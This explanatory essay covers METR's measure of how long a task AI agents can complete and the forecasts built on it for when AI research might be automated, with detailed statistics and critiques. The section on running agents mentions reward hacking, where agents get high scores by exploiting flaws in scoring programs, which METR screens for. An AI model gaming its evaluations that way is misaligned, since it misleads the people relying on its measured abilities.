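# Forecasting automated AI research from the growing length of tasks AI agents can complete

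## What the forecast claims and the steps it takes

Since March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has published a graph of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps without help. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. On METR's tasks, the length that agents can handle has grown exponentially. Forecasters have extended this trend to projects that take a person a month, and used it to estimate a date by which AI could do most of the work of AI research.

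Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached tasks that take a human about one working week, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. They remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

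### What a time horizon is

Two of METR's tasks illustrate the scale. One is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a competent person about nine minutes. The other is to make a Python program for testing trading strategies on past data run thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip, without breaking anything the program already does. That takes about eight hours. Both are examples from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) that introduced the graph.

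Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to that decline for each agent and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. That length, measured by how long the task takes a person, is the agent's 50% time horizon, usually just called its "time horizon". An agent also has an 80% time horizon, which is shorter because the standard is stricter. For OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, the 50% time horizon was around 110 minutes. The nine-minute bug is well below that and the eight-hour rewrite is well above it, although o3 did complete several tasks that take people more than four hours.

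The forecast concerns frontier models, which are those with the longest measured horizon when they are released. Besides the horizon, its other basic quantity is the doubling time, which is how long the horizon of the best available models takes to double.

### How people misread the graph

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A long run also doesn't prove a long horizon. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has still only done one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could have split the problems between them. The long tasks METR has in mind are harder to divide, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next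 fault.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do someone's job for a day, partly because METR times skilled people who are new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few real problems from their own code, the maintainer needed five minutes for one of them and an outside contractor needed 81. An agent that matches the contractor on such a problem has replaced five minutes of the maintainer's day. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score.

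The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the horizon can be very different elsewhere. METR (2026), a January note by one of the paper's main authors, puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models are bad at interpreting images. It also gives Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

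The 50% success rate that defines the horizon combines tasks an agent always completes, tasks it always fails, and tasks with mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager therefore can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon and expect it to be done, and some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98% or so. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated. Even if the agent needs human help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

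The horizon estimates for individual models are also much less certain than the growth rate across models. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Estimates this imprecise can't show whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. The growth rate is more certain because a task suite (the fixed set of tasks on which METR measures horizons) that is too easy will lengthen every model's horizon together and leave the slope about the same.

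People still read their own expectations into the graph. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes techno-optimists who take it as proof that human-level AI is close, safety advocates who take it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. METR doesn't measure job losses or the chance of an AI takeover. Some critics think the graph deserves much less attention than it gets. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human timings come from a tiny, biased sample of METR's peers. METR has been open about the tasks being artificial. The complaint about the sample matters more for what "two hours" means than for how fast the number grows.

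### Where the idea came from

The idea of rating an AI system by human time is older than the graph. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the researcher Richard Ngo suggested it as a way to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a skilled person can, as a matter of degree. A system counts as a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. A one-second AGI would have to answer trivia and recognise objects. A one-hour AGI would have to sit exams, write short articles and do most of the tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI would have to do things like found a startup, write an operating system and make new scientific discoveries. Ngo thought that the systems of the day were one-second AGIs, were close to being one-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

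In the discussion under the post, Ngo also guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, an extrapolation he called very rough. That is a doubling about every five and a half months, not far from the seven months METR later measured, though Ngo was guessing about nearly all mental work and METR measured a narrow part of it.

One commenter, who had worked on the design of a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), doubted that task length was the right measure. The commenter thought AI might soon be able to summarise a 10,000-page book, which takes a person a month. But a month of original research on an unfamiliar device involves building up concepts that exist nowhere on the internet, and the commenter thought language models would not be able to do this without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at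 the same time, but he expected the dates to be closer together than people without his framework would guess. Forecasters still depend on his being right about that, since a date for "month-long tasks" means little if AI can do some of them ten years before others.

Kwa and colleagues narrowed the proposal so that they could measure it. They replaced "most cognitive tasks" with tasks that a program can score, and "beats most experts" with reaching a set standard half the time. They ran models released from 2019 to 2025 on 170 software and research tasks that take a person between about a second and 30 hours. METR explained in its announcement of the result, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that length ought to matter because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge that any single step needed.

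The paper's best-known claim is that within five years, if its results carry over to real software work, AI systems will be capable of automating many software tasks that now take people a month. The claim is about software tasks, although the word "software" was added to the paper's title only in a later revision. The further step to automated AI research appears mostly in other forecasts, such as the more elaborate AI Futures Model. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher has published a simplified version of that model that estimates the time until near-full automation of AI research.

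### From the graph to a date

The forecast starts from a measured horizon, such as o3's 110 minutes in April 2025. It then applies a growth rate, which the paper puts at one doubling about every seven months over the long run. The forecaster also chooses a threshold horizon, the task length they consider enough for automating AI research. The usual choice is a month of human work, or 167 working hours. That is about 91 times o3's horizon, or six and a half doublings. At seven months each, these doublings take a little under four years and end around the start of 2029. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through all their models instead of starting from o3, which lay above the trend, and their central estimate for the month-long horizon was mid-2029.

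To turn this benchmark calculation into a date for automated AI research, the forecaster has to make three harder choices. The first is how often the agent must succeed. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50% in the paper's data, so requiring 80% adds at least two doublings to the forecast. The second is how to allow for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, rarely penalize a single mistake and involve no colleagues or rivals. The forecaster can raise the threshold, add a delay, or argue that the difference hardly matters. The third is whether to adjust for a change in the trend, which may speed up or slow down. Kwa and colleagues thought that training models specifically to act as agents could speed it up, as could AI that helps with AI research, while limits on the growth of computing power could slow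 it down.

Forecasters accept such crude inputs because, with exponential growth, some large errors change the forecast date by only a few years. If every horizon on the graph were ten times too long, making up the difference would take slightly more than three doublings, or just under two years at seven months each. An error in the doubling time matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait.

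Kwa and colleagues gave their mid-2029 estimate a narrow 80% interval, about two years wide. It covers only noise in the data and a few choices of method, and leaves out possible changes in the trend and doubts about real-world work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

### Why a month, and why AI research

One reason the paper gives for the one-month mark comes from Ngo's list, in which a system that could outperform experts given a month would be writing large applications and making discoveries, so its economic effects and dangers would be hard to miss. Kwa and colleagues add that a month-long horizon on software tasks is not the same as Ngo's one-month AGI.

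The other reason for choosing a month is that a new employee has usually learned enough about the company by then to start being useful. An agent with a month-long horizon might pick up context in the same way, and could then also do work that depends on knowing the project. This would remove much of the gap between the contractor's 81 minutes and the maintainer's five. There is little evidence for this argument, attractive as it is. Learning a job can take anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year, and METR's original tasks are all self-contained. According to METR's January note, most projects that last months involve collaboration, but none of the tasks includes back-and-forth with a person, so even a three-year horizon would not show whether an agent needed a manager's feedback. A month is best treated as a convention, and a forecaster who chose a week or a year instead would not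 be obviously wrong.

AI research gets particular attention because agents that can do it could produce better agents, and progress could then feed on itself. This possibility is called recursive self-improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that are often made together. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research completely. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. For the second to hold, more capable models have to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to increase the total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce models that are more capable again. The extra labour might not increase the total effort if researchers, human or AI, have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Extending METR's trend line is relevant to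 the first claim but doesn't settle the second.

By late 2026 neither claim was purely hypothetical. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as follows. Capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because, as METR's evaluators state, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

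If the finding is right, it makes the forecast both more urgent and more complicated. The simplest version of the forecast assumes that the doubling time stays constant until agents can automate AI research. But agents that already do part of the research may be shortening the doubling time. If so, a line fitted to the years before they could help would give too late a date.

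## How a time horizon is measured

METR measures every horizon on its graph the same way. It collects tasks, pays people to do them and times how long they take, runs an AI agent several times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. The statistics are fairly simple, and most of the difficulty lies in collecting the tasks and timing people.

### The tasks

The largest source of tasks is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The problems take people between a minute and 30 hours. Each has a sentence to a few paragraphs of instructions, some starting files, and a program that scores the result.

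RE-Bench supplies a handful of eight-hour problems in research engineering, the practical work of AI research, such as writing training code and improving a model's measured score. In one, the participant gets a language model whose table for turning words into numbers has been shuffled, and has to recover as much of the model's performance as possible.

The remaining tasks are 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Kwa and colleagues wrote them because the oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, fail everything in HCAST and RE-Bench and couldn't be plotted without very short tasks. They didn't run any models on the tasks while writing them, to avoid favouring one model over another.

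The original suite, TH1, had 97 HCAST tasks and seven from RE-Bench. In January 2026, METR updated the suite to TH1.1, adding 73 HCAST tasks, removing 15 tasks and revising 53. METR typically removed or revised a task because its description was confusing, its scoring contained a mistake, or an agent could easily get the score without doing the work.

After these changes, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though the models were the same. Most of the difference came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. In a March note on the modelling behind the horizons (METR, 2026), Alexander Barry treats the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

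### Timing people

METR hires contractors with professional backgrounds in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the HCAST tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the agents. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than other people. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 on the HCAST tasks in the original suite.

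METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks in a custom web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every task. In RE-Bench, everyone instead gets a fixed eight hours to achieve the best score they can, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, so the threshold for success may be a little high.

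A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because people's times on a task tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicts the models' results better.

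If nobody completed a task, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take a human, sometimes with an expert's help. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 had no valid human timing.

### Running the agents

METR turns a model into an agent by connecting it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns the results of its commands. Staff choose and adjust the scaffold using a separate set of practice tasks. According to METR's description of its current practice, they then run the agent six independent times on each task, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. The original paper used eight runs.

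The staff then look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people flag others. Several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide which to score again. The staff also check that the agent had a large enough budget to finish. An evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, and much of that time goes to repairing tasks and infrastructure.

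Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. For HCAST, this mark is the target the contractors had to reach.

Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. That figure would be only about 60% if the runs were independent and had the success rates that the standard curve predicts. An agent can mostly either do a task or not, so the precision of a horizon depends much more on the number of tasks than on the number of runs per task.

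### Fitting the curve

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success, p, depends on the task's human time, t, in the following way:

log(p/(1−p)) = a − b·log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, p/(1−p). An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten has odds of 9 to 1. On the right, log₂(t) goes up by one each time the task doubles in length, and b is how far the log-odds fall with each doubling. The number a reflects how capable the agent is overall. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the time horizon is the t at which log₂(t) = a/b.

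A small example can be worked by hand. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten on tasks that take people 16 minutes, and in three out of ten on tasks that take 256 minutes. These lengths are convenient because log₂(16) = 4 and log₂(256) = 8. The odds are 9 to 1 on the short tasks, with a logarithm of 2.20, and 3 to 7 on the long ones, with a logarithm of −0.85. Then:

b = (2.20 + 0.85) / 4 ≈ 0.76

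a = 2.20 + 4 × 0.76 ≈ 5.24

log₂(horizon) = a/b ≈ 6.89

The horizon is therefore about 118 minutes. The same line puts the agent's 80% horizon at about 34 minutes.

The curve can go exactly through the results for two task lengths but not for 228 tasks, so METR uses a computer to find the a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, which are groups of similar tasks such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

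Kwa and colleagues compute the confidence interval by bootstrapping. They draw task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draw tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fit the curve again. They do this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows roughly how much the horizon would vary if METR used different tasks of the same kind.

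METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The next version, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the specific number literally. There are few very long tasks, and their human completion times are more often guesses.

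### Errors in the human times

The fit treats every human time as exact, but the times are least reliable for the long tasks that matter most for recent models. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five and estimated the other 26. The suite contains exactly five RE-Bench tasks, so these are probably the same five. If they are, METR has no measured time for any HCAST task that long, and the eight hours on the RE-Bench tasks is a limit METR chose.

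Barry estimated the size of the errors using tasks that several people had completed and tasks that had both an estimate and a later measurement. About 80% of individual human completion times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but a task whose length was only estimated has no attempts to average.

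Errors like these don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones that somebody overestimated. This probably stretches the long end of the scale and inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the human times, measuring how much the horizons grew, and extrapolating backwards to times with no error. The correction cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to seven hours and 38 minutes. Barry has little confidence in the exact figure and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. The correction hardly changed the horizons of models released before Opus 4.5.

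A 36% cut is about two-thirds of a doubling, or four and a half months of progress if the time horizon doubles every seven months. It would shift a forecast by that much only if the forecaster started from the newest model and gave the older ones no weight.

The human times could also be wrong in the same direction for every task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if all the times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Transformer published the complaint that METR timed a tiny and biased sample of people, and this factor gives some idea of how much such a bias could matter. An error of that size could move a forecast by about eight months if horizons double every seven months.

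It would barely change the growth rate, though. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. Including the random uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, which might bias the measured doubling time, and asked METR for the data. If they did, the long tasks would look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. The measured horizons would then be too low, more so for recent models than for older ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

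METR thinks its times are probably longer than someone familiar with the work would need, because the contractors are new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tested problems from METR's own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes a further objection and reanalyses the trend with higher-quality data. Someone evidently from METR's side conceded in the discussion that they would have liked 170 high-quality private tasks, with human timings for all of them, but had not had enough time. They also pointed out that using fewer tasks and only the two years since GPT-4 made the error bars on the growth rate 6.9 times larger. That is a fair defence of the larger suite, although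 a large sample of poor measurements can still be wrong in ways that error bars don't show.

### When people fail

METR discards failed human attempts, although more than a third of the attempts on HCAST failed or had some other problem. Kwa and colleagues did this partly because working out how people's chances of success rise with time on each task would have taken far more attempts than they could collect. They also thought that many failures had nothing to do with the difficulty of the task. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and some seem to have got bored or been interrupted. The payment scheme added to these failures, because a contractor could often earn more by guessing or giving up early and moving on to another task.

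But keeping only the successes makes tasks look shorter than they are. If five people try a task and only the two quickest finish, their average leaves out the time the other three would have needed. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect that they have underestimated how long these tasks take, and think they may have underestimated the pace of progress too.

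ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's correction for random error lowers them by a similar amount, so applying only one correction could easily make the newest models' horizons less accurate.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human contractors, using the same method as for the models, and got about an hour and a half. METR had paid the contractors to work for up to eight hours on a task, so one would expect a horizon closer to eight hours. They consider the lower figure artificially low, for the same reasons that led them to discard the contractors' failures.

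*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses these data to propose a different horizon, the length of the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's contractors. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period, and would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

Comparing models with people directly makes sense, since people don't always succeed either. But this version depends heavily on the failures that METR distrusts, and people who gain by giving up early are a poor standard for reliability on long tasks. The point where the two curves cross is also hard to extrapolate reliably, because when their slopes are similar, a small improvement in the model moves it a long way.

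### How much the curve matters

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but even strong agents occasionally fail easy ones. The fit can account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower, which can lengthen the horizon of an agent near the top of the scale.

An agent's measured horizon can grow even when the agent gets worse, as a variation on the earlier example shows. Suppose a stronger agent succeeds on 95% of the 16-minute tasks and 60% of the 256-minute tasks. Its horizon is about six hours and 40 minutes, which is longer than any task it attempted. If it instead succeeds on only 90% of the 16-minute tasks and still on 60% of the 256-minute tasks, the curve is shallower and reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon rises to eight hours.

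Barry found the same effect in the real data. Opus 4.6 failed some runs on tasks under 15 minutes, and counting those failures as successes reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%, which was still within the published confidence intervals.

Of the versions compared, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it. This suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

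A mistake in METR's calculation made the problem worse. Until March 2026, the calculation included a term that penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves too shallow. Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A few tasks can also matter as much as the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's from almost 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from four RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded almost every time and Opus 4.5 at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry suspects that the result mainly shows how noisy a horizon is when it depends on so few tasks.

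The success curve's two numbers can't describe its top and bottom separately, so an agent that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR acknowledged in its January note that a more flexible curve would be better, and said it hadn't used one partly to keep the method easy to understand.

In the discussion under *how to game the metr plot*, another critique on LessWrong, a METR employee answered doubts about the logistic curve by fitting a deliberately crude alternative. The error bars became huge, but the exponential trend remained. The employee explained that the tasks are spread fairly evenly across the doublings of human time, and that models' raw scores on them have risen at a roughly steady rate. The exponential growth in horizons therefore depends on using human time as the scale, not on the logistic curve.

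### Whether equal steps are equally hard

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped the assumption and used METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty changes with human time.

Their Model 1 replaces log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve that can rise steeply in some places and stay flat in others, but never falls. All the AI models share the same curve and slope. Model 1 probably worked because the curve is shared, since Barry had tried a separate flexible curve for each AI model and those did no better than the simple formula.

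Model 2 comes from item-response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. The model gives each task its own difficulty. The time humans take predicts part of that difficulty, the task's family accounts for another part, and the rest is specific to the task. The model also allows for repeated runs of the same task tending to have the same outcome.

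To make the comparison fair, each model was fitted on four-fifths of the task families and scored on its predictions for the remaining fifth, and this was repeated until every family had been held out. Both models did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures.

In this suite, a task's estimated difficulty for AI models rises fairly steadily with the time humans take to complete it, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's graph.

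The contractors' recordings may explain part of this. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of them and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Some of these tasks may therefore have longer recorded times without being harder.

The flat stretch mainly affects models from the time of GPT-4, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For some of them, the new estimate is outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models, the three methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They found that their estimates of the models' general ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's formula may measure general ability on the suite rather well, even where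 its conversion into minutes is wrong.

Gregory Lewis makes a broader version of this point in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall lack a proper scale. A forecaster can accept this and still use the graph, because the forecast only has to predict when agents will be able to do tasks of a given length. This requires task length to keep doubling on schedule, but the doublings don't have to be equal gains in ability.

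How difficulty rises with human time is unknown in the range that matters most for that schedule. No task in TH1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, and a work-month is 167 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same nearly straight line. METR has since moved to much longer tasks with TH2, the suite behind the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, but finding several people who will each spend weeks on the same problem is expensive. If difficulty rises more steeply beyond 30 hours, the last doublings before a month will take more progress than the earlier ones did, and if it flattens again for a stretch, they will take less.

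## Estimating how fast the horizon doubles

METR gets its growth rate from a straight line. Kwa and colleagues took the horizon of each model that was at the frontier when it came out, converted it to a logarithm, and plotted it against the model's release date. They then used ordinary least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points. With logarithms to base 2, the line is:

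log₂(h) = c + s·d

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date in days, c is a constant, and s is the slope in doublings per day. The doubling time is 1/s. For models up to o3, the slope was about 0.0048, or one doubling every 207 days.

Taking the logarithm of the horizon turns exponential growth into a straight line and gives short horizons as much influence on the fit as long ones. Predicting four seconds for a model whose measured horizon is two seconds counts as the same size of error as predicting four hours for one whose horizon is two hours.

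Two models are enough for a rough check of the doubling time. GPT-2 came out in February 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, and o3 came out 2,253 days later with a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, which is 11.7 doublings, or one every 193 days. The regression gives a longer doubling time partly because o3 lies above the line fitted to all the models.

METR argues in its January note that the slope would be about the same whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds. This slightly understates the effect. In the two-model calculation, the doubling time would be 165 days with a half-second horizon and 203 days with a three-second one, though the slope of the full regression changes less because other models also help determine it.

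As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates when it calculates the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data and not from the procedure.

### How the window and the suite change the answer

When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026, it published doubling times on both suites for three time windows. It gave 95% confidence intervals, shown in brackets, for three of the six figures.

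| Models released since | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 horizons for the oldest models |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day estimate on TH1 replaces the paper's 207 days and includes models released later in 2025. The longest doubling time in the table is about 2.2 times the shortest, but the difference compounds. Horizons grow about 3.6-fold in a year if they double every 196 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

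The estimated doubling time can also vary with the set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. They suspect the difference comes from the human completion times used for SWE-bench. These are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code a little, and on the easiest problems they fall furthest short of the time METR's contractors needed. That makes the weaker models' horizons too short, so later models seem to have improved faster than they did.

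### Why the January 2026 revision changed the slope

The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of the older models and raised those of the newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. Besides the changes to GPT-4 and GPT-5, o3's horizon rose by 29% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

Comparing an early model with a late one shows the effect. On TH1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-5, released 877 days later, had a horizon of 138 minutes. That is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On TH1.1, the same models had horizons of 3.5 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days.

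METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It had also moved its evaluations to new software, but that explains little, because three models that it ran on the new suite had nearly the same horizons with the old software as with the new. The two post-2023 figures are also based on overlapping but different sets of models.

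The 196-day doubling time since 2019 appears in both columns because METR "stitched" the second trend together. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to their scaffolds to run on TH1.1, so METR kept their old horizons and joined them to the new horizons of later models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both fits share these three oldest points, which strongly influence a line that spans six years. The stitched points also lie slightly farther from a straight line than the original points did.

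All these figures predate METR's March 2026 correction to its success curves. The correction shortened recent models' horizons more than earlier ones, so it must have lengthened the estimated doubling time a little. If it had cut GPT-5's horizon by 20%, the largest cut to any recent model, and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time in the comparison above would rise from 148 days to 156.

### A long window or a short one

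The long window has more data and covers a far wider range of horizons, so an error in measuring any one model matters less. It also leaves less room for choosing the window after seeing the data. Anyone who starts the window where the graph looks steep will get a steep slope, some of which may be luck. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and early 2025 because it depended on only seven frontier models. In January 2026, METR still called the long-run slope, a doubling every six to seven months, one of the most important numbers to estimate.

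Doubling times estimated from short windows can be quite unstable. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time on METR's suite at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from that year's models on the same suite.

Recent trends also depend on the longest tasks, whose human times are mostly estimates. In the January note, METR credits Tom Cunningham with the point that a consistent error in those estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose the estimates were twice the true times, and that this doubled the newest models' horizons. By late 2025, the measured horizon had doubled about six times since 2024, so removing one doubling would lengthen the doubling time for that period from 89 days to about 107. The horizon had doubled more than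 twelve times since 2019, so the doubling time for the longer period would only rise from 196 days to about 213.

A short window has the advantage of excluding older models, which may be a poor guide to how current ones improve. Starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024, developers trained models specifically to reason at length before answering. If this changed the growth rate, a line fitted to all models since 2019 would average the old and new rates instead of estimating the current one. Even the original data showed some sign of a change, because o3 was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

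Cotra had to choose between the two in January 2026, when forecasting the longest horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra wasn't sure whether growth had sped up, so raised the median forecast only to 24 hours, which by early March seemed much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also much closer to the estimates from the short windows than to the one from the long window. For a forecast made at the end of 2026, seven months is hard to defend as the central estimate, but it is still a reasonable guess at the doubling time if growth slows.

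### Other curves through the same points

A doubling time only makes sense if growth is exponential. METR fitted three curves to the horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. Under linear growth, the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year. Under exponential growth, it is multiplied by the same factor every year. Under hyperbolic growth, it speeds up until it becomes infinite on a particular date. The exponential curve fitted much better than the other two.

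METR rejected a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, because it saw no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so when the data cover only that part, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) objected that METR had dismissed the S-curve without showing enough evidence. They fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that the curve passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

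That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so a few recent models with long horizons largely determine their fit, and models before GPT-4 have little effect. METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

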